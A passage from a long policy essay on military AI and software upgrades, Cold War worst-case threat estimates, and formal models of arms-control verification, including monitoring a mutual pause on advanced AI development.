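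Old hardware can also delay new software. The F-35 fighter needed a faster processor and more memory before it could run a long-planned set of upgrades called Block 4. The software for the new computer was so late that the Pentagon stopped accepting new jets in July 2023. It resumed a year later, accepting jets with an interim version suitable only for training. In September 2025 the GAO reported that Block 4 was at least five years late and more than $6 billion over its original cost estimate. All 110 F-35s that Lockheed Martin delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days. These figures are public, so a Chinese planner could learn that some of the F-35's most feared improvements had not arrived.

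Training operators and collecting data also take time. Operators have to learn what a new version does differently, and Ukraine has created separate military jobs for particular types of drone. A recognition model needs new images whenever the enemy changes how its vehicles look. Drones at the front collect these images every day, but an army at peace has to stage them, buy them or guess what the vehicles will look like.

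### How long a lead lasts

In October 2025 Russian forces began using thick fog to hide their vehicles from Ukrainian drones, most of which had ordinary daylight cameras. They broke into the city of Pokrovsk in early November. Ukraine then fitted many of its drones with thermal cameras, which detect heat through fog. Russian gains peaked at about 27 square miles a day at the start of December and fell to four by the end of the year. Axe attributes the decline to the cameras, though heavy Russian losses probably contributed. The advantage lasted about two months, long enough to help Russia in Pokrovsk, and Ukraine ended it with new hardware rather than new software.

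Huntington expected this sort of catching up, and the Geran's history helps explain why it is often quick. The original Iranian engine was a copy of a German one, and Russia later replaced it with Chinese copies of the same design. The United States and China have built their own versions of the Shahed. The improved antennas, modems and cameras were largely commercial products, which another army could also buy if the supplier was willing. Every drone that crashes behind enemy lines also gives the other side a sample.

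Using a weapon also teaches the enemy about it in less obvious ways. TWZ notes that repeated use of Patriot gives Russia chances to study how it works. If Russia did build a decoy that fools the PAC-3's radar, it may have learned how from the interceptors Ukraine fired at its missiles. This risk gives a state another reason to hold back its best software.

Combat data is harder to copy than a drone. Ukraine's defence ministry now uses AI to analyse combat operations systematically, and the Austrian military expert Gustav Gressel, whom Welsch cites, says that Ukrainian strikes at 30 to 100 kilometres have since become much more successful. Other reforms at the ministry may also have contributed. Ukraine can also share this knowledge selectively. In April 2026 it agreed to exchange military data with Germany, which Gressel considers an enormous advantage for German arms companies.

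But some of this data goes out of date quickly. A library of Russian and Ukrainian radio signals from 2023, centred on two frequencies, would have been a poor guide by 2025. Pictures of tanks should stay useful for longer, at least until crews change their camouflage. An army's lead in data may therefore depend more on how much it is still collecting than on how much it has stored, which favours a country at war. Hegseth's two decades of American operational data also look somewhat less valuable, since most of it comes from wars against enemies with few drones and little jamming.

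Computing power probably matters less for small drones than for analysing thousands of strikes or retraining many models at once. A richer state might stay ahead in those tasks even if its rival copied every drone. The war in Ukraine offers little evidence on this, because neither side is a leading AI power. Gressel judges that Ukraine held a clear technological lead in drones in spring 2026, but warns that the Russian army has so far adapted to every challenge.

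Published cases may also make leads look shorter than they are. The fog and the antennas are well known partly because the other side noticed them and responded. An army that found a lasting advantage would try hard to keep it secret, so articles like Axe's would be less likely to cover it.

### When nobody is shooting

Patriot's own history shows that such changes can take longer in peacetime. Its designers built it to shoot down aircraft. In 1986 the US Army changed the software so that it could also engage short-range ballistic missiles, according to CSIS. The change was mostly code, but the army didn't deploy it until July 1988, nearly two years after Patriot intercepted a test missile in September 1986.

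An upgrade to the Patriot air-defence system first mattered in war in 1991, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. Patriot had received further upgrades by then, but RUSI still describes its performance as unsatisfactory. One fault was a timekeeping error in the software that grew the longer the system ran without a restart, and the US Army had not expected a battery to stay on for days. On 11 February Israel passed on data that revealed the problem. The army released corrected software on 16 February, but it did not reach the Saudi city of Dhahran until 26 February. The day before, a battery there that had been running for more than 100 hours failed to engage a Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers. The GAO set out this sequence in 1992.

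The fault had gone unnoticed through years of peacetime ownership, but war exposed it and led to a fix within about two weeks, roughly the fast end of Bendett's range for Ukraine. A Soviet planner in 1988 who prepared for the best Patriot that the new software might allow would have been preparing for a weapon the Americans did not have. The Americans could not have corrected the mistake, because they did not know about the fault either.

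## Whether states arm against the worst case when they cannot see

The Soviet planner preparing for an imaginary Patriot is hypothetical, but American planners did spend four decades guessing at Soviet weapons. The United States has since declassified most of its forecasts, and some Soviet records are open, so historians can compare the forecasts with the weapons that existed.

Raymond Garthoff writes in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that American analysts, when in doubt, often leaned towards the most plausible worst case, because they thought an overestimate would only mean paying for too much insurance. Nobody asked directly whether policy should meet the most likely threat or the most dangerous one. The pessimists' argument depends on this habit of leaning towards the worst case, but the forecasts were sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

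| Subject of the forecast | What American agencies expected | What the Soviet Union had |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers, forecast in 1955–57 | 700 to 800 | At most 150, plus 50 tankers |
| Intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, forecast in 1957 | Up to 500 | 4 |
| Medium-range missile launchers, forecast in 1960 | 250 | 709 by 1964 |
| Intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, forecast in 1964 | 400 to 700 | 1,371 |
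| Accuracy of improved missiles, estimated in the late 1970s | Half of warheads within 220 to 280 metres | Half within 350 to 400 metres |
| Yearly growth in military spending from 1976 | 4 to 5 percent | About 2 percent |

### Bombers and missiles that never appeared

The feared Soviet bomber fleet became known as the "bomber gap". By 1958, photographs from U-2 spy planes and a closer study of Soviet aircraft factories had shown that it did not exist. But Congress had already reacted in 1956 by giving the air force over $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested, mainly for bombers. The United States eventually built 744 B-52s, about as many heavy bombers as it had expected to face. It would have built many of them anyway, since the B-52 was replacing an older aircraft.

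The "missile gap" followed in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. As late as December 1960, US Air Force intelligence thought there might be 1,200 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1965. The actual number of launchers was 209. The army and navy made much lower forecasts from the same evidence. When Soviet missile tests stopped for a long period in 1958 and 1959, the air force concluded that the missile worked and that deployment had begun. The CIA, army and navy correctly suspected technical trouble. The air force would operate most of the missiles the United States built in reply, so a high forecast suited its budget, and the evidence was too uncertain to rule one out.

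*Understanding the Arms Race* (Gray, 1982) lists the missile gap among the shocks that made the United States raise its defence effort, along with the Korean War and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In March 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress for money to speed up the Polaris missile submarines and double Minuteman production capacity. Satellite photographs ended the scare that autumn, but the United States still added 1,060 long-range missiles and bombers between 1963 and 1967. The false estimate of Soviet missile strength helped to start the buildup, but it cannot explain why the buildup continued for years after the agencies had corrected their estimate.

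In his 1967 speech, McNamara said that the Soviet Union had few missiles in 1961 but could have built many, and that the United States prepared for that possibility. He said it would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. His account is the most direct testimony in the pessimists' favour, because he was in charge of the buildup. But he was resisting pressure for a large missile-defence system at the time, so it suited him to present the earlier overbuilding as a warning.

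### Forecasts that were too low

By the early 1970s many supporters of arms control believed that American exaggeration drove the arms race. Paul Warnke, who later ran President Carter's arms control agency, warned that unnecessary weapons would bring "only a comparable response from the other side". Arms Control Wonk (2014) recounts that in 1974 the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter called this kind of reasoning a "portentous tautology".

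Wohlstetter collected every long-term forecast of Soviet missile and bomber numbers he could find in the defence secretaries' annual statements to Congress from 1962 to 1972, and compared them with what the Soviet Union actually deployed. He found 51 forecasts, most with a high and a low figure. The middle of the range was too high only twice, and even the top of the range fell short of the real number 42 times.

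Some critics accepted this but thought the forecasts had improved. Wohlstetter replied with the example of a forecaster who predicts every year that a rival will add ten missiles, when the rival actually adds 100. In the first year the forecast total is 10 percent of the real one. By the tenth it is 910 out of 1,000, or 91 percent, because 900 of the missiles already exist, even though the forecaster is no better at predicting new ones. When Wohlstetter left out the silos that the Soviet Union had already built or begun, the forecasts typically included only about a third of the new ones.

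Part of the explanation may be that the missile gap had embarrassed the agencies and made overestimates disreputable. They also assumed that Soviet leaders would be satisfied with a few hundred missiles, because that was enough to deter an attack. Analysts made a similar mistake in forecasting medium-range missiles, which could reach Europe but not the United States. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) points out that the Soviet Union, which Germany had invaded in 1941, concentrated at first on threats close to home, while Americans worried about a nuclear Pearl Harbor. When American analysts lacked evidence, they often relied on a theory of what the other side wanted, which could lead to overestimates or underestimates.

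A low forecast does not rule out worst-case planning, since a government can add a safety margin to any number. Wohlstetter answered that American spending on strategic forces had fallen from $32.6 billion in 1952 to $7.7 billion in 1976, both in 1976 dollars, which hardly suggests an arms race. But spending is a poor measure of strength here, because the United States was putting several warheads on each missile. In 1980 it still had 9,200 strategic warheads to the Soviet Union's 6,000.

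Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone objected that Wohlstetter was attacking a straw man, because nobody believed the Pentagon always exaggerated. But Stone himself had written that it "invariably exaggerates the Soviet threat". George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's former science adviser, went further in The New York Review of Books and argued that the real threat had seldom exceeded the official worst case. Wohlstetter's count shows that this is wrong for missile numbers in the 1960s, and Kistiakowsky himself conceded that the agencies had missed much of the Soviet buildup after 1966.

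He had a better case on missile defence. In the late 1960s a network of installations that the Americans called the Tallinn system spread across the Soviet Union. The CIA gradually concluded that the system could shoot down only aircraft, but the Defense Intelligence Agency insisted that it could stop missiles. Pentagon officials used the fear of Soviet defences to justify missiles with several independently aimed warheads, which could overwhelm them. The United States deployed the first of these missiles in June 1970. Two years later the superpowers agreed to limit missile defences severely, but the United States kept the extra warheads, which it also wanted for attacking Soviet missile silos. Still, both sides in Washington could see the Tallinn installations. They disagreed about how well the equipment inside worked.

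### The right number and the wrong accuracy

By the late 1970s American intelligence knew how many missiles the Soviet Union had, but not how accurate they were. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, used Soviet archives to check the American estimates. In October 1977 the Soviet Union began testing improved versions of three missiles. Most of the changes were to the guidance system and the stage that releases the warheads, while the missile bodies stayed almost the same. This is probably the closest Cold War case to a software upgrade.

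The American estimate put the new missiles' typical miss at about two-thirds of its real size, and the consequences of such an error are larger than they sound. Suppose that a warhead destroys a silo if it lands within 300 metres, and that an attacker aims two at each of 1,000 silos. If half of all warheads land within a distance *c* of the target, a standard formula gives the chance that one warhead fails to destroy its silo:

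chance of failure = 0.5^((300/*c*)²)

When *c* is 250 metres, in the middle of the American range, one warhead fails 37 percent of the time and both fail 14 percent of the time, so about 136 silos survive. When *c* is 375 metres, in the middle of the Soviet range, one warhead fails 64 percent of the time and about 412 silos survive. The formula ignores missile malfunctions, which would increase the number of surviving silos in both cases.

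Projections like the first one convinced many Americans that their land-based missiles would soon be open to a surprise attack. This "window of vulnerability" helped open the way for two new missiles, the MX and the Trident II. According to Podvig, the Soviet force's ability to destroy silos in 1991 barely matched what American intelligence had credited it with a decade earlier. The agencies had corrected their accuracy estimates by early 1984, but the United States still began deploying the MX in 1986.

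The alarm also depended on taking the highest estimates of Soviet accuracy, explosive power and reliability at once. If each of three qualities independently has a one-in-ten chance of being as good as a planner fears, the chance that all three are is one in 1,000. A planner who assumes that a drone has the best plausible navigation code, recognition model and jamming library would be making the same mistake. These three would not be fully independent, though, because a state with good engineers is likely to do well at all of them.

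Trachtenberg (2020), in *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?*, maintains that Wohlstetter's and Gray's analyses still hold up. Wohlstetter's does for missile numbers in the 1960s. But the bias later reversed, and Garthoff found in a declassified CIA review that the agencies overestimated the pace of Soviet modernisation every year from 1974 to 1986. They expected ten of 17 new or improved weapons too early and only one too late. American forecasts of numbers therefore erred in both directions, sometimes enormously, while the later forecasts of quality were mostly too high. Much less is known about Soviet forecasts, though Garthoff thinks they also exaggerated Western strength considerably.

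### When hiding strength replaces building it

The Cold War record shows what one government did. Researchers use formal models to work out what any government would do if it understood its situation and calculated well, and their results differ on whether uncertainty leads to more weapons.

Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori published a model in 2008 that explains why states keep their strength uncertain. Two states secretly decide how much to arm, then bargain over a dispute. If one always chose the same level, the other could work it out without a spy and adjust its own forces to take advantage. Each therefore has a reason to be unpredictable, even though the resulting doubt can make the bargaining fail. A similar situation arises in Fearon's model when one state has five units of arms, the other has four, and an attack needs an advantage of 1.5 to 1. The stronger state could win if it built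 one more unit and the weaker did not. But the stronger state would save its money if it were sure the weaker would build, and the weaker state would save its money if it were sure the stronger would not. In both models, each state weighs what the other is likely to do and sometimes chooses not to build.

In another 2008 paper, Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström showed how doubt can take the place of weapons. A small state may or may not have acquired dangerous arms, and it can refuse to let inspectors find out. If the doubt alone deters a stronger rival, the small state has less need to buy the arms. Compulsory inspections would expose an unarmed state and give it more reason to arm, so openness does not always slow an arms race. Iraq before 2003 is the usual example of a state that was vague about weapons it no longer had. The result depends on the stronger state becoming cautious when in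 doubt, as it does in this model. A rival that responded by doubling its drones would offset the reduction in arms.

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager studied technology races in which states can gain speed by taking less care over safety. As Gan (2026) notes in *Agreements Have a Clock*, they asked how the danger depends on what each state knows about the other's capability and on how decisive a small lead would be. Sharing information could make a close race more dangerous and an uneven one safer. Suppose that proper testing takes a month. If two states learn that they are a week apart, either could win by skipping the tests, but if they learn that one is a year ahead, neither gains much by skipping them.

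### Can an upgrade that nobody sees provoke a reply?

If Red secretly doubles the effectiveness of its drones and Blue never finds out, Blue will order what it had already planned to. On this view, hidden upgrades should calm an arms race because they give the other side nothing new to react to.

Gray's account of the Cold War supports part of this argument. He found "very little detailed action and reaction" between the superpowers, even though each could see much of what the other was building. A new strategic weapon usually took five to ten years to develop, and Soviet industry worked to five-year plans, so neither side could easily design a reply to a weapon that might change or disappear before the reply was ready. From 1980 to 1982 the Americans could not decide how to deploy the MX, and Gray joked that this denied the Soviet General Staff "a fixed target". Software that changes every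 month would be harder still to plan against. Domestic bargaining also shaped weapons plans. The Carter administration's plan for 200 MX missiles was a compromise between the air force and a senator who thought a larger force would look like preparation for a first strike.

However, a worst-case planner responds to what a rival might have done, so it does not need to see an upgrade. In 1976 a panel of outside experts known as Team B reviewed the official American estimates of Soviet strength. American intelligence had found no sign that the Soviet Union was developing a way to detect submarines without using sound, but Team B treated the lack of evidence as ominous. No such threat emerged. If Blue thinks this way, it will build more drones whether or not Red has improved its code. Red would then do better to install the upgrade, since it faces the larger Blue force either way.

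Gray's evidence also allows for less precise reactions. He thought the Soviet Union paid more attention to the overall level of American military effort than to individual weapons, and that dramatic political events moved the American public more than briefings about gradual Soviet improvement. A government that cannot see its rival's code may still react to the speeches, budgets and purchases it can observe.

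A state's public statements and military budget are often worse guides to the threat it poses than its weapons are. In 1961 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told Western reporters that his country's interceptors could "hit a fly in outer space". Kistiakowsky thought that such boasts were meant to hide weakness, and that they helped the Americans who wanted multiple warheads. Officials in the Carter and Reagan administrations cited the rapid growth of Soviet military spending to justify spending more, until CIA analysts found in 1982 that they had overstated that growth and that Soviet weapons purchases had hardly grown since 1976. A large budget also reveals little about intentions. In a version of Fearon's model with one state that wants territory and another that only wants to be safe, the state that wants safety arms more on average.

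Chips are a newer signal, and they give a rival some information. In Gan's model of a race to build advanced AI, a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has paused, but only 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader. The numbers are illustrative, but a government that could count a rival's chips and not see the results would have good reason to worry, though it still would not know what the chips were being used for.

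Collecting more signals does not necessarily help. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a computer system called VRYAN to predict an American attack from indicators such as the amount of blood in American blood banks. The KGB rewarded its agents for sending reports, so they sent many, and much of the data was worthless. Paul Scharre gave this account in a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025.

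### What the United States and China see now

Official documents from China and the United States treat uncertainty as a reason to move faster. China's 2019 defence white paper warned of "technology surprise" and a growing technological gap, and said the country had to do more to modernise its armed forces. The Pentagon's annual reports to Congress on Chinese military power describe China's plans for "intelligentized" warfare, which would use AI at every level of the armed forces. The reports draw heavily on Chinese doctrine and stated goals, so they are better evidence of what Chinese commanders want than of how well their software works.

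Hegseth's preference for speed over caution in the 2026 memorandum resembles the Cold War analysts' reasoning and does not depend on how good Chinese AI is. But all these documents were also meant to win support for budgets or reforms, so they show how officials justify a decision, which may differ from how they reached it.

The spending figures do not yet look like a race. Scharre told Rodriguez that AI accounted for roughly 1 percent of the US defence budget. The Pentagon's request for the 2026 fiscal year is consistent with this, with $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, or about 1.4 percent of some $960 billion. More than two-thirds of that money was for uncrewed aircraft, and only about $1.2 billion was for software that would work across different kinds of machine. The $13.4 billion therefore overstates spending on code, although it also leaves out AI inside programmes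 with other names. The previous year's request listed $1.8 billion for AI, but under a narrower heading, so the apparent sevenfold increase is mostly due to the broader category.

China publishes no comparable figure. In 2021, researchers at CSET estimated from Chinese military purchasing records that the armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, close to the American figure at the time. China's total official defence budget grew by 7.2 percent a year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate it would rise by 42 percent in five years, short of the 50 percent that Wilmes and van Waas required before they called a simulated buildup an arms race. The official budget is weak evidence either way because it does not show how much of the growth went to AI.

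Scharre prefers to call the rivalry an "adoption competition". Armies that acquired tanks still had to work out how to use them, and he thinks finding the best use for AI will likewise matter more than having it first. If so, a government that fears falling behind has more reason to change how it trains people and buys software than to double its stock of drones. Its rival would find these changes even harder to assess than code, because their effect depends on how well thousands of officers use what they have.

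The 1 percent figure also dates from three months before Hegseth's memorandum, so it cannot show how spending responded to the new policy. A small share can hide rapid growth, too. If AI took 1 percent of a constant budget and spending on it doubled every year, that spending would quadruple in two years but still take only 4 percent of the budget.

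## Whether a state can prove compliance without exposing its forces

A government could spare its rival much of this guesswork by letting inspectors look at its forces. Few governments do, although both sides in an arms race could save money if each were sure the other had stopped. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the usual obstacle is inspection itself, because inspectors who see enough to confirm that a state is complying may also see how to defeat its forces. They call this the transparency-security trade-off and use a formal model to work out when it prevents a deal.

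### When a state's own spies are enough

In the model, Blue watches Red, which may arm in secret. The two have a dispute, over territory for example, and in each period Blue offers Red a settlement. Under an arms control deal, Red agrees not to arm and Blue offers better terms in return. If Blue catches Red cheating, it withdraws those terms and both sides do what they would have done without a deal, which may mean an arms race or a war. Suppose Blue has only its own spies and satellites to rely on. A deal is then possible if, and only if:

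δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| δ | How much a benefit in the next period is worth now, as a fraction of its full value |
| λ | The chance that one period of cheating succeeds |
| τ | The chance that Blue detects cheating that has not yet succeeded |
| k | What one period of cheating costs Red |
| S | The surplus, meaning what the two sides together gain from a deal compared with having none |
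| W − V | What Red gains if cheating succeeds, compared with facing punishment |

The left-hand side is the expected punishment, and the right-hand side is Red's temptation, the expected gain from cheating minus its cost. Blue can reward Red with at most the whole surplus. Blue withdraws the reward if cheating succeeds or if Blue detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.

Suppose δ is 0.95, S is 2 and W − V is 6. These values are invented, and keeping them the same in every row is a simplification.

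| | λ | τ | k | Punishment | Temptation | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, visible hardware | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.05 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Slow, hidden software | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.52 | No |
| The same software, better monitored | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.52 | Yes |
| Fast software, certain detection | 0.6 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.90 | 3.37 | No |

The deal on hidden software fails because Blue would hardly ever notice the cheating. A low chance of detection is realistic for software. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research with much of a physical footprint, and that the research needs relatively few chips. In this example, though, a 20 percent chance of detecting Red's cheating would be enough for the deal to hold.

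With fast software, even certain detection is not enough, because Red has a 60 percent chance of finishing before Blue can respond. In these examples, better monitoring can make up for secrecy but not for speed.

That depends on how long Blue takes to react. If a period is a month, a 60 percent chance of success is about 3 percent per day. If Blue could check and respond every day, it would need only a 7 percent daily chance of detecting the cheating. Keeping Red's gain at 6 may also overstate the danger of speed. A state that can arm this quickly could do so without a deal, so it may have less to gain by breaking one. If the gain were 3, certain detection would be enough after all.

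Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring reveals nothing except cheating, some deal is always possible, however fast Red can arm. Blue would learn of the cheating at once, and would be no worse off militarily than if it had never made the deal. But they assume that each period in their model is short enough for Red to achieve little before Blue can react. If Red can install an upgrade on 1,000 drones overnight, that assumption holds only if Blue can also react within hours.

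They also assume that Blue learns immediately when cheating succeeds, because Red would reveal its new strength to get a better settlement. That makes sense for a nuclear weapon, but a state may prefer to save a software upgrade for a war. If success stayed hidden unless Blue detected it, the minimum chance of detection in the slow-software case would rise from 19 to 27 percent. But a secret upgrade would not win Red a better settlement, so it would be worth less to a state that did not expect to fight.

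The model has no false alarms either. Coe and Vaynman think that a modest number would not change their results, but that frequent ones would make a deal harder because Blue might punish Red when Red had complied. Software could have this problem, since permitted updates could set off frequent alarms.

### What inspectors learn by accident

Red can make any violation easier to detect by admitting inspectors, but this could harm Red if they saw anything besides violations. Inspectors looking for banned targeting software on a drone might also notice which radio frequencies it can use, and Blue could build jammers for those frequencies. Blue might then gain more from using what it had learned than from keeping the deal.

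A deal with inspections must therefore give Blue at least as much as it could get by exploiting the inspections, and Red at least as much as it could expect from expelling the inspectors and arming. In the slow-software example, this becomes impossible once exploiting the inspections would leave Blue about 1.45 better off than having no deal. This holds even if the inspectors catch every violation, because the whole surplus is only 2 and part of it must go to Red to keep it from arming.

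How much inspectors learn by accident depends on what else is near the sites they visit. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman defend this omission, arguing that access to the bases could also have shown the United States what to attack.

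By 1996 Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, almost always at presidential palaces or sites belonging to its Special Security Office. The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam Hussein also lived in them. The office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. Meanwhile, the United States was helping his opponents, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people planning a coup. On captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. High-level American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

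Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, reject the common view that Saddam was bluffing to deter Iran. If they are right, Iraq is a poor example of the deliberate vagueness that Baliga and Sjöström had in mind. But much of the danger inspections posed to Saddam's regime came from the fact that the United States was also trying to overthrow it.

Between the world wars, Britain wanted to hide shortages of war material. France wanted inspections before it would accept limits on armies and air forces, since a civilian aircraft factory could soon switch to bombers and conscription could quickly enlarge an army. The Allies had inspected Germany closely after 1918, and both British and French officials thought this had worked. But in 1932 the Admiralty warned that inspectors would discover that some British stocks were dangerously low. Britain had promised at Locarno in 1925 to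 help France if Germany attacked, and ministers feared that France would stop believing the promise if it saw "the bareness of the cupboard". Large warships were the only exception, because spies could easily see a battleship under construction.

A state with poor drone software would have the same reason as Britain to keep inspectors out. Its rivals may be planning for much better drones than it has, and their mistake protects it. Inspection would then reduce worst-case planning but could also make an attack more tempting.

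Governments can sometimes redesign inspections to reveal less. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles. American officials later decided they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would have had the same access to American factories. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 set narrower inspections. At one Soviet factory, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the others. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals resisted inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. A government can therefore overestimate how much inspections would harm it.

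Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe another INF problem much like the one with drones. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Their warheads differed, so inspectors could tell the missiles apart by measuring neutron emissions. Fujimoto and Benz see no comparable test for AI. Methods for examining a model's internals are too immature to produce evidence that all experts would accept, let alone two hostile governments.

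The rivalries that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. States in all of these rivalries faced a trade-off between proving compliance and protecting their forces, but that trade-off need not have caused most of the spending. Some of these states would have refused limits even if inspection had posed no risk to their security.

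### Twenty-four technologies

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) looks for the same problem in 24 technologies, from early firearms to hypersonic vehicles. It scores each one on how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and on how many purposes it serves in the armed forces and the economy. Some technologies changed over time, so the 24 produced 29 cases. Inspectors have to look more closely when military use is hard to distinguish, and a close look reveals more about everything else that depends on the technology when it has many purposes.

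| | Few purposes | Many purposes |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to distinguish | 2 cases, with agreements in both (such as long-range rockets since 1970) | 16 cases, with agreements in all, though victors imposed three of them on defeated states (such as warships and artillery) |
| Military use hard to distinguish | 6 cases, with agreements in three (such as nuclear and chemical technology) | 5 cases, with an agreement in one (biological weapons, without any system of verification) |

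Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". Besides biotechnology since 1953, it contains cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006 and space technology since 1970. The pattern is striking, but they scored the technologies themselves, knowing which agreements existed. They also record no proposal to limit motor vehicles, so that case does little to explain why negotiations fail.

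Limits on ballistic missiles became easier to agree once missiles could be told apart from space rockets. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. The United States wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets were larger and took off from well-known sites. The United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the SALT agreements followed.

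Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for this success. Vaynman and Volpe think the rockets mattered more, and cite a 1971 estimate in which American intelligence emphasised how different the two kinds had become. Both changes happened at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which was decisive. If it was the change in the rockets, a state that wants an agreement on software could start by making its own systems easier to tell apart.

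### The anti-satellite talks

Space weapons, by contrast, became harder to distinguish from peaceful spacecraft. In the 1960s satellites had few uses, and American intelligence was confident that it could recognise an orbiting weapon. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it.

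In 1978, the United States and the Soviet Union began talks on banning anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American space shuttle, which had not yet flown. The Americans replied that they would never use it as a weapon, but could not find a way to prove this. They also worried that Soviet satellites might carry hidden weapons.

Inspections could have helped with both problems. But by then armed forces used satellites for navigation, targeting and intelligence, and businesses were starting to depend on them too. The Reagan administration reported in 1984 that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify, and that the disclosures needed for closer checks could create "an unacceptable risk". Talks failed in 1979, 1982 and 1989.

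Poor relations between the superpowers, which some scholars blame for these failures, do not fully explain them. The two sides signed SALT II in June 1979 and the INF Treaty in 1987, and the first talks had stalled well before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. The difficulty of verification was real, but it was also convenient for the Reagan administration, which had another reason to dislike a ban after announcing a plan in 1983 to develop missile defences, some of them in space.

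### Where military software belongs

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to join drones and cyber weapons in the dead zone. Most military software seems to belong there. Satellites can't photograph code. Engineers can train a model to recognise tanks with much the same tools they would use for pedestrians, and can switch a drone between the two models in minutes. Copying code costs almost nothing, so many different weapons may run versions of the same program, and a weakness that an inspector found in one might exist in all of them.

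Still, the scheme does not fit software perfectly. Vaynman and Volpe excluded components and anything that merely improves another weapon, so they did not test their theory on most of the software in this debate. They also measured how hard it is to distinguish military from civilian use, which is seldom the main difficulty with military software. A Patriot battery, for example, is obviously military, but outsiders cannot tell whether its software is good.

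It also makes a difference which part of a weapon an agreement would limit.

| What the agreement limits | How others could recognise a violation | What inspection might expose | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small drone's recognition model | Only by testing or studying the model | Weaknesses that other weapons share | Anti-satellite weapons |
| A separate program that controls firing | By inspecting that program and its connections | Fairly little, if engineers isolate it | Nuclear plants |
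| The number of large drones and launchers | By counting them from outside | Very little | Warships |

The comparison with nuclear plants is encouraging. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so outsiders need inspectors to tell which it is doing. States accept these inspections partly because nuclear plants are separate from the rest of their forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but mentioned no risk to other parts of the country's defence.

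Mittelsteadt proposes isolating the software that fires a weapon, which would give that software the same advantage. A recognition model is much harder to isolate, because its purpose is to guide the rest of the drone. Whether states can agree to limit a program may therefore depend partly on how engineers design the weapon around it.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour where states cannot check capabilities, much as Lamberth and Scharre propose for uncrewed ships. But a state then discovers a violation only after the damage is done.

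### A freeze that becomes harder to police

Inspectors may also discover cheating too late for their government to respond. Gan models two countries that agree to pause development of the most advanced AI for 36 months. If the country that is behind started cheating on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up, so the leader has that long to discover the cheating and resume its own work.

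In the model, the countries choose how much monitoring to pay for. More monitoring means that inspectors are likely to discover cheating sooner. The minimum that deters a country from cheating is:

monitoring needed = temptation to cheat ÷ time available to respond

In Gan's main example the temptation is 0.383, so a response time of 12 months requires 0.032 findings a month. At that rate inspectors would have a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat in time, which is enough to deter cheating because a country that gets caught loses the benefits of cooperation. But neither country will pay for more than 0.056 findings a month, since monitoring would then cost the country more than it gains from the pause. The agreement can therefore last only while the response time is at least 6.9 months.

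The time the follower would need to catch up through a secret programme shrinks even while both countries comply. They keep adding computing power during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later progresses faster. After a year of compliance the follower could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years in 5.7. From month 18.9, the agreement's drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

If monitoring were half as expensive, cooperation could last until month 31.8. By then the pause would end before a cheat could catch up, and the model would no longer apply. If monitoring were twice as expensive, the agreement could never start. Separately, if the leader needed two months to restart its work, cooperation would end at month 10.9.

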